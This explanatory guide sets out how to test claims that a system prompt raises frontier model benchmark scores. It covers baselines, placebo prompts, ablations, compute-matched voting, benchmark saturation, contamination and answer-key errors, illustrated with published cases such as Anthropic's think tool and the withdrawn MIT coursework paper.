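# How to check claims that a system prompt substantially improves frontier model performance

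## What such a claim says and how a prompt can raise a score

A system prompt is a block of instructions that a language model receives before the user's message and that applies to the whole conversation. Companies use system prompts to tell a model what product it is part of, which rules it must follow and what tone to take. Many users write their own, and some publish them with the claim that they make a leading model score higher on difficult tests or behave more safely. The text may be a persona ("You are a world-class physicist"), a request to try hard, or a reasoning protocol, which prescribes the steps the model should think through before it answers. All of these are prompt wrappers, meaning fixed text that people put around a task to try to get better answers.

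Testers check such claims on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of marking the answers. The grader, which does the marking, may be a program that looks for the right letter in a multiple-choice answer, a suite of software tests that the model's code has to pass, a second language model, or a person. A run is one pass of the model through all the questions, and its accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions, so 120 correct out of 200 gives 60%. The same model with the same prompt often scores slightly differently on a second run, because models usually pick their words partly at random.

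The system prompt is one part of the harness, the software around the model that also supplies tools, memory and retries. The rest of the harness can greatly affect a score. In an extreme case from Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one in one environment of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Because a score depends on the model, prompt, tools, time limits and grader together, anyone who credits a gain to the prompt has to show that nothing else changed.

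### The six parts of a complete claim

Nobody can check the sentence "this prompt makes the model 20% better", because it leaves out most of what a second tester would need. A complete claim gives:

1. the prompt, word for word;
2. the baseline, which is the condition that the prompted model has to beat, such as the same model with no system prompt;
3. the model and its settings, including the exact version;
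4. the questions, and how many of them there were;
5. the grader;
6. the size of the gain, with both scores and the number of runs behind each.

The settings can outweigh everything else on the list. Terminal-Bench 2 tests models on command-line tasks under a time limit. According to Lambert, reruns with limits three to five times longer changed GPT-5.2's score by 6 to 15 percentage points with the same prompt. Testers also can't control some settings. They used to be able to make runs more repeatable by lowering the temperature, which governs how much randomness enters the choice of each word, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave it out of their requests.

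Most public claims lack at least one of the six parts. Hejman (2025), in *Tau² Benchmark*, reported that a rewritten prompt had raised the success rate of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, by 22%. The benchmark simulates customer-service conversations, here for a telecom company, and Hejman had asked Claude to turn the company's policy documents into checklists. The post is more open than most and includes the model, the task set and the command that started the test, but Hejman released the two versions of the policies only after readers asked for them. He used 20 of the more than 100 telecom tasks and ran each twice. The success rate rose from 55% to 67.5%, so the reported 22% gain amounts to five more successful conversations out of 40 (27 instead of 22).

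By contrast, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* prints the prompt in full. Its three short instructions tell the model to keep going until the problem is solved, to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each action. OpenAI says that together they raised its internal score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, by "close to 20%", but it doesn't report the score without the instructions or the number of runs.

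Research papers often lack repeated runs too. In *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), Zeng, Lan and colleagues reviewed 171 results from nine papers on methods that automatically improve prompts and other instructions for AI agents. None of the results included an estimate of how much the score varies, and only six were averaged over more than one run of the method.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published a claim that is nearly complete. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, a place to write down thoughts in the middle of a task, and added a system prompt with examples of how to use it. It tested the model on the airline part of τ-bench, in which the model serves simulated customers under a company's rules. Anthropic named the baseline (no think tool and no extended thinking, Claude's built-in reasoning mode), published an example of the prompt and gave both scores. It also tested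 four configurations, including the tool without the prompt, so readers can see roughly how much each part contributed. The claim's weakness is the tasks themselves, since 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or wording, according to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard page at Princeton.

### Percentage points and relative gains

In that experiment the success rate rose from 37% to 57%, a gain of 20 percentage points. Relative to the starting score of 37%, that is a gain of 54%. Both figures are correct, and Anthropic printed the relative one next to the two scores. The Decoder, a news site, then reported that Claude had performed 54 percent better than the baseline, but left out the scores. A reader of that sentence can't tell that Claude still failed 43% of the tasks.

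The same absolute gain is a larger relative gain when the baseline is lower. A five-point increase is a relative gain of 10% from a baseline of 50%, but 100% from a baseline of 5%, so readers can learn little about a prompt from a percentage gain without the two scores.

OpenAI's "close to 20%" could mean percentage points or a relative gain, and the two imply quite different baselines. The company's best score for GPT-4.1 on SWE-bench Verified was about 55%. If that was the score with the three instructions, the baseline was about 35% if the gain was 20 points, or about 46% if it was a relative 20%. OpenAI's launch announcement for the same model was clearer. It labelled differences in points "%abs" and gave GPT-4.1 a score of 54.6%, which was 21.4 points above GPT-4o and 26.6 points above GPT-4.5. IT Brew (2025) still reported the two differences as the older models' scores, which by subtraction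 were 33.2% and 28.0%.

### From "think step by step" to reasoning models

The belief that a few words can transform a model's performance comes from credible research. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let it continue from there. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, the accuracy of a leading OpenAI model of the time rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, a 61-point gain that was clearly real even without a statistical test. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

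Researchers immediately began looking for better sentences. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes a program that generated and scored candidate instructions. The program found a longer version of the same idea, ending "to be sure we have the right answer", that raised scores by 3.3 points on MultiArith and 2.3 on GSM8K. Expert roles became popular in the same period, on the theory that a model told it was a distinguished mathematician would write like one.

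*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career" to ordinary prompts and reported a relative improvement of 115% on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult problems. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a human expert, the average score of six models on human-written prompts rose only from 10.16 to 10.61, or to 11.92 with the best of the eleven phrases chosen for each task. The 115% figure matches the mean of two best-phrase gains, 17% over the human-written prompts and 213% over a set of machine-written prompts that had scored only 2.39 without the phrases.

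*Some 2025 LLM System Prompts* (Branwen, 2025) describes the usual way to write a system prompt as copying agreeable-sounding lines from other people and hoping they work. Branwen looked into one user's complaint that Claude could not do the simplest copyediting, and traced it to an old ChatGPT system prompt the user had pasted in, which made Claude say almost nothing. He gave his own prompts a quick check on a short story and wished for better benchmarking.

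Reasoning models produce a long chain of thought before answering, even without a prompt asking for one, because their training rewarded it. OpenAI's o1, released on 12 September 2024, brought this approach to a wide public. OpenAI kept the chain of thought hidden, and Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers could no longer see what the model had done with a complex prompt. This makes it hard for anyone testing a reasoning protocol to tell whether the model followed it at all.

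Official advice has also reversed. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* describes "think step by step" as unnecessary for reasoning models and sometimes harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says old prompts often over-specify the process because earlier models needed more help staying on track. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, taking instructions out of system prompts improved scores in a sample of internal coding tests by "roughly 10–15%" and cut the amount of text that the models processed by 41–66%. This is a vendor's advice, with no published runs, and OpenAI calls the ranges directional. It is again unclear whether the score gain is relative or in percentage points.

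In 2022, the baseline was a model that answered without first working through the problem. Frontier models now work through problems without being asked, and users can get more reasoning by raising the effort setting. To beat today's baseline, a protocol has to contribute something besides more reasoning.

### Seven routes to a higher score

A prompt can raise a score in at least seven ways, and they differ in what they imply about the model.

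The simplest way a prompt can raise a score is by supplying missing information. An airline's AI agent cannot know that the company forbids changes to its cheapest tickets unless someone gives it the rule. These gains are real and often large, and they are the main reason businesses write system prompts, but they are not evidence that the model reasons better.

A prompt can also change the model's strategy. "Let's think step by step" made a model work through the intermediate sums instead of guessing. Kojima and colleagues' results fit that explanation, because scores changed little on two arithmetic sets whose problems need no chain of steps. One rose from 74.6% to 78.0% and the other fell from 72.2% to 69.6%.

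Those intermediate sums also gave the model more computation. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so a protocol with five obligatory stages adds computation by making the output longer. This makes it hard to tell whether the strategy or the extra computation raised a score, and Lambert notes that comparisons rarely control how many tokens each model may use. The think-tool experiment partly separates the two. In the airline tests, extended thinking alone did about as well as the bare tool, while the tool with its prompt of worked examples did clearly better, so the examples seem to have added something that extra thinking alone did not. Anthropic has since changed its advice and now recommends the improved extended thinking over the separate tool in most cases.

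Other gains come from the answer format. The model already had the right answer, and the prompt made it write that answer in the form the grader accepts. Kojima and colleagues ran StrategyQA, a test of yes-or-no questions, with two different phrases to elicit the final answer. Adding "step by step" raised the score from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase but lowered it from 54.3% to 52.3% with the other. Such effects can account for very large improvements. Zeng and colleagues audited reported gains and found that one added sentence typically reproduced 90% of the gain.

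A prompt can also raise a score by changing how the model behaves. A model may be able to do a task and still fail it because it stops halfway to ask for permission, declines to answer, or skips the final check. OpenAI's instruction to GPT-4.1 to keep going until the problem is solved addresses a habit of this kind. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show an ability it already has, whether through a prompt or some other method. Prompts can still do this with the newest models. Much of the advice in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* concerns GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to propose a next step and wait for confirmation, and the suggested prompts tell it to carry on. A user who adopts them may well see more finished tasks and would be right to call that an improvement, but could easily conclude, wrongly, that the prompts had made the model more intelligent.

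A prompt may also raise a score by triggering memorised answers. Benchmark questions leak into training data, and a wrapper that names the exam or mimics the layout of the original web page may help the model reproduce a solution from that data. Wrappers can also contain the answers. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, another Princeton leaderboard, removed one agent's results because its file of worked examples included questions from the test.

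Finally, a score can rise by chance. Each time a benchmark is rerun, some answers flip from wrong to right and others from right to wrong, and sometimes the flips happen to favour the new prompt. The total score hides most of these flips. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) found up to 17 changed answers behind a net change of one question, and some answers also changed when the same prompt was rerun.

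Each route leads to different expectations about what will happen when somebody tries the prompt elsewhere.

| Route | On other tests | On other models |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Gain only where the questions call for that information | Nearly every model gains, unless it already knows the facts |
| Strategy | Gain on tasks that suit the method, little on one-step questions | Fades in models that already work this way |
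| More computation | Gain on hard problems; a higher effort setting does the same without the prompt | Largest in models that otherwise answer at once |
| Answer format | Vanishes when the grader reads for meaning | Only models whose usual format the grader rejects |
| Behaviour | Gain where the old habit cost points, possibly a loss where it earned them | Varies with each model's habits |
| Memorised answers | Vanishes on newly written questions | Only models that met the questions in training |
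| Chance | Vanishes on average, even when the same test is run again | No consistent pattern |

A single prompt can raise a score by several routes at once. Of OpenAI's three instructions to GPT-4.1, one asks for persistence, which changes behaviour, and another asks for planning, which changes strategy and also lengthens the output. OpenAI reports that explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, so most of the gain of "close to 20%" probably came from the other two instructions.

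### An invented claim

Suppose someone publishes a reasoning protocol for a frontier model and reports a test on 198 multiple-choice science questions, the same number as in the GPQA Diamond benchmark. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) reports that human experts score 81.3% on that benchmark. The model answers 139 questions correctly (70.2%) without the protocol and 155 (78.3%) with it. The gain is 16 questions, or 8.1 percentage points, which is 11.5% in relative terms. Each score comes from one run. The protocol's author wrote ten drafts, tried each once on the same 198 questions, and published the one that scored highest.

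## The baseline: what the prompted model is compared with

The invented protocol reportedly raised a model's score from 139 to 155 correct answers out of 198. The lower score comes from a test "without the protocol", which could mean that the model had no system prompt or that it had the default prompt of a commercial chatbot. Its reasoning may also have been switched off, or it may not have been told how to format its answer. The protocol would show a different gain over each of these baselines.

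### Six baselines

| Baseline | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | The text helps by some route |
| The product's default prompt | People who use that product would gain by switching |
| Placebo prompt | The special ingredient helps, beyond length and tone |
| Short competent prompt | The long text beats what a sensible person would write in five minutes |
| Same model with equal computation | The gain is more than the effect of extra tokens |
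| Same harness without the text | The text raised the score, and not the tools, memory or retries |

An empty prompt is the easiest baseline to run, but a gain over it can come from any of the seven routes. The company's default prompt also matters as a baseline because people who use a chatbot through its app usually can't remove it. A custom prompt that helps a model with no other instructions may add nothing to the default prompt, or may conflict with it.

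A placebo prompt resembles the real prompt in length and tone but lacks the ingredient that supposedly improves performance. For a 400-word protocol with five stages of reasoning, the placebo could be 400 words on the importance of careful science, with no stages. If the model answered 139 questions correctly with an empty prompt, 150 with the placebo and 155 with the protocol, the stages would account for only 5 of the 16 extra correct answers. Kojima and colleagues ran a simple version of this test in 2022. When they replaced "Let's think step by step" with "Abrakadabra!", accuracy on MultiArith was 15.5%, slightly below the 17.7% with no added phrase, so the meaning of the phrase mattered. A placebo can also distract the model and lower its score, which makes the real prompt look better than it is, so testers should run an empty prompt as well.

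A short competent prompt names the task, the required answer format and any rule that the model cannot infer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* similarly recommends that developers start from a fresh baseline, with the smallest prompt that still meets the product's requirements. *SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2026) used two baselines, an empty prompt and the single sentence "Let's think step by step". Its program assembled long system prompts from a stock of 9,000 components and tested them on 42 benchmarks with three fairly small open models. The best prompts improved on the empty one by about 10% and clearly beat the single sentence, but the effect on larger models was minimal.

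Nottingham's *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'* describes a similar search with Claude Opus 4.5. "You are a helpful assistant" and all the longer prompts scored 100% on ten mathematics problems. The problems were too easy to show any difference between the prompts, but the program still replaced the short prompt with longer ones.

### How a baseline becomes too weak

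Switching off the model's reasoning is the most effective way to make a protocol look good. GPT-5.5 has a reasoning setting that runs from "none" to "xhigh", with "medium" as the default. Comparing a step-by-step protocol with the "none" setting roughly repeats the 2022 experiment and will probably give a similar result. The plain model should run at least at its default setting, and preferably at a higher one too. OpenAI warns that more effort sometimes makes results worse, so a tester who tries several settings should report the results for all of them.

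A low token limit can also distort the comparison. If the limit cuts off the model before it reaches an answer, the grader marks it wrong, and any wrapper that gets to an answer sooner will seem to improve the model's reasoning. A limit of this kind reversed the result in one case from *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), by Tran and Kiela. They compared one model working alone with multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model divide up a problem or debate it, and gave both sides the same allowance of reasoning tokens. *PACE* (2026) reanalysed their figures. Debate led by 7.7 percentage points at 100 tokens, when both sides' reasoning was cut short. At 500 tokens debate was 1.2 points behind, and from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens the single model led by 2.3 to 3.5 points. Testers can catch this problem by reporting how many answers hit the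 limit in each condition.

Both conditions should specify the same answer format. If the system prompt being tested ends with "give your answer as a single letter" and the baseline has no such line, part of the gain may come from that line. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, adding one sentence to the baseline usually recovered most of the reported gain.

Unequal tuning is harder to correct. A tester may be comparing a prompt that was revised for months with a baseline that was drafted once, on the day of the test. A fair tester gives the baseline a similar number of drafts, or asks someone who doubts the claim to write it. Long tuning doesn't guarantee an advantage, though. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, their programming harnesses. METR (2026), an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete, reported that in its earlier tests these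 harnesses were probably no better than its own plainer ones.

### GPT-4 and the MIT coursework

A baseline that gets one attempt will also lose to a method that gets several. The best-known example is from June 2023, when Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 with the right prompting could answer every question in a test set drawn from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. The set had 288 questions, and the reported scores rose steadily as the researchers added techniques:

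| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 90% |
| With similar solved questions as examples | 93% |
| With step-by-step reasoning as well | 95% |
| With self-criticism as well | 97% |
| With expert personas as well | 100% |

The scores don't measure what each technique adds, because the researchers didn't run each technique on all 288 questions. GPT-4 graded the answers against the official solutions. The researchers kept answers that got full marks and tried the next technique only on the remaining questions, so the score could never fall, whatever the next prompt contained. A student who guesses at random on four-option questions would get 25% on the first attempt. If the student could guess at random again after every wrong answer, the score would reach 76% after five attempts (1 − 0.75⁵).

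Retries also give the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it accepts one in five wrong answers, a model given five attempts would pass about 67% of the questions it cannot solve (1 − 0.8⁵). The fair baseline would have been five plain attempts at each question, with the same grader and stopping rule.

Within days, three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, published a detailed critique of the paper, *What follows is a critical analysis*. They reran the plain GPT-4 test and had people mark the answers. Of the first 96 answers, about 58% were correct, compared with the 90% the paper had reported, and 32% were incorrect. The marking was preliminary, and outside volunteers did some of it. According to the technology site Wccftech, the students also found ten questions that nobody could have solved as written, so a perfect score on those meant that the solution had leaked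 into the prompt or that the grading was wrong. iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked* (2023) recounts that leaks did occur, with some solved examples so close to the test questions that the students compared GPT-4 to someone who had been given the answers just before an exam.

Iddo Drori, a co-author, withdrew the paper nine days after posting it, with a note about missing permission to release the data. AI has since become able to do much of what the paper claimed. In an August report, an MIT committee accepted that AI can already do many of the problems and assignments in MIT classes (MIT, 2026). That is not evidence that the 2023 prompts, whose separate effects nobody measured, improved performance.

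### Matching the computation

Suppose that in the invented test the plain model writes 4,000 tokens per question, and that the protocol makes it write 12,000. For the price of one protocol answer, a tester could collect three plain answers and keep whichever letter at least two of them agree on. Researchers call this majority voting, or self-consistency. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three are right is

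*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

The plain model got 139 of 198 questions right, so *p* is about 0.702. The formula then gives 0.787, or about 156 correct answers, one more than the protocol achieved. On these assumptions, the protocol's five stages of reasoning improved accuracy no more than asking the model three times would.

However, these assumptions overstate the benefit of voting because they treat all questions as equally hard. If the model instead always gets 90 questions right, always gets 38 wrong, and has a 70% chance on each of the other 70, a single plain run still averages 139. The vote then averages only about 145, and the protocol leads it by ten questions. Voting can even lower accuracy on a hard question, since the formula gives the vote a 35% chance of being right when a single run has a 40% chance. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) cites earlier work in which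 extra votes improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones.

A tester has to run the vote rather than just calculate its gain, because real gains vary a lot. In *Early Signals, Strong Decisions* (2026), a plain vote over about five answers improved on a single attempt by 2.8 to 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the questions. The tester should also decide in advance what to do when all three answers differ (taking the first is a simple rule). Essays and computer programs are hard to vote on, but there the tester can raise the plain model's effort setting until it uses as many tokens as the protocol.

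"Equal computation" also depends on which tokens the tester counts. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared voting with a system that checks mathematical reasoning step by step. Per problem, the checker read 71,628 tokens and wrote 44,761, while one plain attempt read 795 and wrote 5,284. The checker therefore used about as many tokens as 8 plain attempts if only written tokens count, or 19 if the tokens read count too. Tran and Kiela counted only the reasoning and left out prompts and final answers. The choice matters for a long system prompt because the model has to read it again for every question, though reading usually costs less per token than writing. It is best to report both counts.

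Several elaborate methods have done badly in matched comparisons. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own work and tries again. Both lost to repeated sampling of plain answers when each method used the same number of tokens. The models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for frontier models, which may well be better at criticising their own work. Tran and Kiela's single model matched or beat the multi-agent systems in several model families once it had enough tokens to finish its reasoning.

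But some gains remain when both sides use the same number of tokens. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that weights some answers more than others in the vote. With a million tokens on each side, it matched or beat plain voting on difficult science and mathematics problems, and in the best case it got nearly the same benefit with about one twenty-first of the tokens. Its advantage was smaller on an easier competition, where plain voting already scored highly. A good protocol could pass the same test, which would be much stronger evidence than a gain over one plain answer.

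### Three documented gains and their baselines

Anthropic's test of the "think" tool is the most informative of the three because it has more than one baseline. Anthropic published these results for the airline tasks, where the last column gives the chance that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeds at a task five times out of five:

| Configuration | One attempt | Five out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Think tool with prompt of worked examples | 58.4% | 34.0% |
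| Extended thinking | 41.2% | 16.0% |
| Think tool alone | 40.4% | 10.0% |
| Neither | 33.2% | 10.0% |

The headline gain, 25 percentage points in the table, is measured against the weakest baseline. The gain is 17 points over extended thinking, which is closer to how people would use the model for hard tasks, and 18 over the tool alone. Most of the gain therefore remains with a better baseline, and most of it comes from the prompt. The text of the same post gives the top and bottom scores as 57% and 37%, and Anthropic doesn't explain why these differ from the table.

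The prompt's contribution is less certain. Its examples may have helped by making the company's rules easier to apply, but Anthropic didn't test them without the tool or with extended thinking, which would have been the strongest baseline. It also didn't publish token counts, although it acknowledges that the tool makes prompts and outputs longer. Anthropic reported much smaller effects elsewhere. The tool alone raised the score on retail tasks from 78.3% to 81.2%, and a version of the tool added 1.6% on average on SWE-bench.

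OpenAI's three instructions for GPT-4.1 are a short, competent prompt, so the comparison is between some sensible advice and none. The gain of "close to 20%" is plausible for that comparison, because GPT-4.1 doesn't reason before it answers, and OpenAI says that without the instructions it is in a "chatbot-like state" and tends to hand control back to the user too early. But OpenAI doesn't describe the baseline prompt, and the gain means something different depending on whether that prompt was empty or was a full set of instructions for software repair with three paragraphs taken out.

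OpenAI also published the much longer prompt it used for its best SWE-bench Verified score. That prompt tells the model that hidden tests exist and that it can solve the problem without the internet. Because these are facts about the benchmark, anyone who tests a rival prompt against OpenAI's should include them in both.

Hejman's baseline for GPT-5-mini was the default prompt, the policy text that comes with the Tau² benchmark. That is a reasonable choice for a company that already uses such a text. With Claude's rewrite of that text, the number of tasks that the model failed on both attempts fell from six to three. Hejman credits the clearer structure, but Claude's summary of the rewrite also lists a section on common AI mistakes and another on common combinations of faults with their solutions. If any of that was new, the rewrite added information as well as structure. To separate the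 two effects, Claude could write a placebo version of the policies with the same length and additions, but in ordinary paragraphs.

Hejman also didn't try the original text with a higher reasoning setting. His claim that the small model now outperformed OpenAI's o3 compares its result on 20 tasks with an o3 score that appears to come from the full set. Newer models, some of them small, have since reached about 99% on the telecom tasks, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*.

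### Taking a long prompt apart

Even a gain over a good baseline doesn't show which part of a prompt produced it. To find out, testers run an ablation, in which they remove or isolate one part at a time, keep everything else the same, and measure how much of the gain that part accounts for.

The tester first divides the system prompt by function, for example into a persona, facts about the task, a method, an instruction to persist and a rule about format. Five parts make 32 possible combinations, which is usually too many to test properly. Twelve conditions are enough to give useful results: the full prompt, the empty prompt, the full prompt with each part missing, and each part alone. If a part is long, the tester can replace it with neutral text to keep the prompt the same length.

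Single-part tests are useful because removal tests alone can mislead. Suppose a prompt contains two differently worded instructions to keep going, A and B, and the model scores 60% with neither, 66% with either one and 67% with both. Removing either instruction lowers the score by only one point, so a tester who only removes parts may delete both and lose seven points. Adding either one to a prompt with neither raises the score by six points. Averaging the two results gives each instruction 3.5 points, which correctly adds up to seven. OpenAI's long SWE-bench prompt tells the model to keep going at least four times in slightly different words, so removing any one of those sentences would probably change very little.

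LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* is a good recent example of an ablation. LatchBio had found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.6 percentage points higher in Pi, a harness with an almost empty system prompt, than in Claude Code on a set of short biology tasks, but 4.8 points lower on long ones. The harnesses differ in their tools as well as their prompts, so LatchBio kept Pi and added two instructions modelled on Claude Code's prompt, first separately and then together. One was to claim only what the data robustly supported, and the other was to keep a to-do list and verify the result before finishing.

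The cautious instruction lowered scores on both sets of tasks. The instruction to plan and verify produced the pattern most like Claude Code's, and LatchBio concluded that prompts, not tools, explained the gap between the harnesses. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the experiment supports. LatchBio wrote biological equivalents of Claude Code's instructions instead of using the originals, and it had only 21 long tasks. It also didn't test whether removing the original instructions from Claude Code would close the gap.

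Another of LatchBio's findings also has a baseline problem. Together, the four versions of the prompt solved 8 percentage points more of the short tasks than the best single version did, and 14.3 points more of the long ones. LatchBio took this to mean that different prompts solve different tasks. But each version had three attempts at each task, so the comparison was between twelve attempts and three. Twelve attempts with a single prompt might have solved just as many tasks.

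Zhang, Ergen and colleagues' program ran a kind of ablation on a much larger scale by keeping the prompt components that helped and discarding the rest. Instructions about reasoning and behaviour, such as breaking the problem down first, soon became common in the surviving prompts. Roles such as "you are an AI assistant" survived far less often than chance would predict, although they are standard in recommended prompts. The models were small ones from 2024, so this is a reason to test personas separately, but it doesn't prove that they fail in frontier models.

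### "Users care about the whole package"

People who publish prompts have a reasonable reply to much of this. They say that if the whole prompt gives better answers, it matters little to users whether the method, the extra tokens or a line about formatting caused the improvement.

That defence is fair when the claim is about the whole package and the baseline is what the user would otherwise have done. A telecom company with GPT-5-mini and a badly organised policy manual may reasonably want to know only whether Hejman's version serves more customers. The company pays for the rewrite once, and Hejman says the small model costs a fifth as much as GPT-5. Comparing the rewrite with a placebo would not change the company's decision, but a larger test might.

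The defence is weaker if a cheaper package does the same job. A user who pays for 12,000 tokens per question should know whether a vote over three plain answers, or a higher effort setting, would do as well. The whole-package claim therefore still needs a comparison at equal cost that reports the price and waiting time alongside the score. The defence also fails if the package contains something users won't have. The MIT result depended on retrying until the answer matched the official solution, which nobody with a real question can do, so it would have been useless in practice even with perfect grading.

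Authors who report that a package works usually also explain why. They say the model scores higher because the protocol makes it reason like a scientist, or because the persona brings out its expertise. These explanations are claims about a single ingredient, so they need a placebo and an ablation no matter how well the whole package performs.

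## The benchmark: room to improve, faulty questions and contamination

Even with a fair baseline, the choice of benchmark can create a gain or hide one. On an easy test, the model makes almost no mistakes for a good prompt to correct. If the model saw the questions in training, a prompt may raise the score just by helping it recall the answers.

### Room to improve

A model that already scores 98% cannot gain five points. Suppose that a protocol corrects one mistake in four and causes no new ones. On a test of 200 questions, its gain depends on how many mistakes the model makes without it:

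| Score without the protocol | Mistakes | Corrected | Score with the protocol | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 20 | 70% | 10 points |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 85% | 5 points |
| 90% | 20 | 5 | 92.5% | 2.5 points |
| 98% | 4 | 1 | 98.5% | 0.5 points |

The protocol is equally good in all four rows, but a tester who used only the easiest test would see one extra correct answer and probably decide that the protocol does nothing. An easy test can also hide harm, because a prompt that makes a model worse at hard problems won't lower its score on a test that has none. It helps to report the share of mistakes corrected alongside the gain in points. The invented protocol raised the score from 139 to 155 out of 198, so it corrected a net 16 of 59 mistakes, or 27%.

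Many familiar benchmarks leave little room for improvement. *HyperLogic* (2026), a paper from researchers at Fudan University and Tencent, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 200 questions from each of seven logic benchmarks. On three of them, every model scored at least 97%. The paper also introduces a harder benchmark in Chinese. The same models scored between 45.6% and 77.6% on its main set of 195 problems, so a better prompt could raise their scores. A further set of 100 problems is too hard for most tests of prompts. No model got more than 16% right by answering directly, though scores rose by 17 to 40 percentage points when the models could write and run code. A prompt that only gives advice about reasoning might not help on such problems but still be useful elsewhere.

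Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common ceilings are. For each of 60 benchmarks, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best model by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is that ratio. The index equals 1 when the models are tied and falls towards 0 as *R* grows. Twenty-nine benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, meaning a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

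That count depends heavily on the researchers' decision to use the square root of each benchmark's number of questions, so that a test of 10,000 questions was treated as if it had 100. They did this to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. When they used the full number, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of five. Some benchmarks that count as saturated may therefore still be good enough for comparing two prompts, if the model makes enough mistakes on them.

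Gains are also hard to detect on small tests. The 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark, has 30 questions. Each answer is worth 3.3 points, so a two-point improvement is less than one answer. Seeing no gain on a test of that size is very weak evidence that a prompt doesn't work.

### Who wrote the test, and which results appear

An author who writes both the prompt and the test can give the prompt an advantage without noticing. For example, someone who thinks models jump to conclusions might write a prompt that warns about trick questions, then a test full of them. The prompt may really improve scores on that test but help little on work with few trick questions.

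*HyperLogic* reports an experiment with this limitation. It used its own software library to work out the answer key, and measured how much the same library helped models that could already run code. The library raised GLM-5.3's score on the hardest problems by 10.6 points and lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 6. Those figures don't show how useful the library would be on logic problems that other people wrote. The simplest precaution when testing a prompt is to use an existing benchmark or get questions from someone who hasn't read the prompt.

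Someone who tests a prompt on several existing benchmarks can choose which results to report. Suppose a useless prompt has a 5% chance of producing an impressive gain on any one benchmark. Over ten independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such gain is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Readers who see only that result cannot know to discount it.

Real prompts also help far more on some tasks than on others. For example, the gains Anthropic reported for its think tool were much larger on airline tasks than elsewhere. If Anthropic had published only the airline result, its numbers would still have been accurate, but most readers would have expected too much improvement on other tasks.

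AI developers have the same freedom with their models. According to Lambert, laboratories tune their models against about 50 internal priorities and publish a subset of the results, and outsiders can't see which public tests influenced the tuning. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on two older tests, MMLU and MATH-500. Saturation is the likely reason, but the paper warns that developers may also leave out a benchmark for strategic reasons or to save money. Anyone testing a prompt can avoid the suspicion of selective reporting by listing the benchmarks in advance and reporting the results for all of them.

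### Wrong answers in the key

Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If the key is wrong for 12 of the 200 questions on a multiple-choice test, a model that gives the right answer to every question scores 188, or 94%. If the model already scores 180 without the system prompt, better reasoning can add at most eight questions, or four percentage points.

Now suppose somebody reports a score of 194 with a new prompt, a gain of seven points. At least six of the answers marked correct must match a wrong key. A model that guessed among four options would match about three of the 12 wrong keys, but a model good enough to get the other 188 questions right should rarely match any of them. The model may have memorised the key, the prompt may contain some of the answers, the grader may accept too much, or the people who checked the key may have made mistakes.

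A tester who knows which questions are faulty doesn't need a score above 94% to detect a problem. If the model gives the answer key's wrong answer to one faulty question without the prompt and to seven with it, something other than reasoning is producing the answers, even if the total score is only 185.

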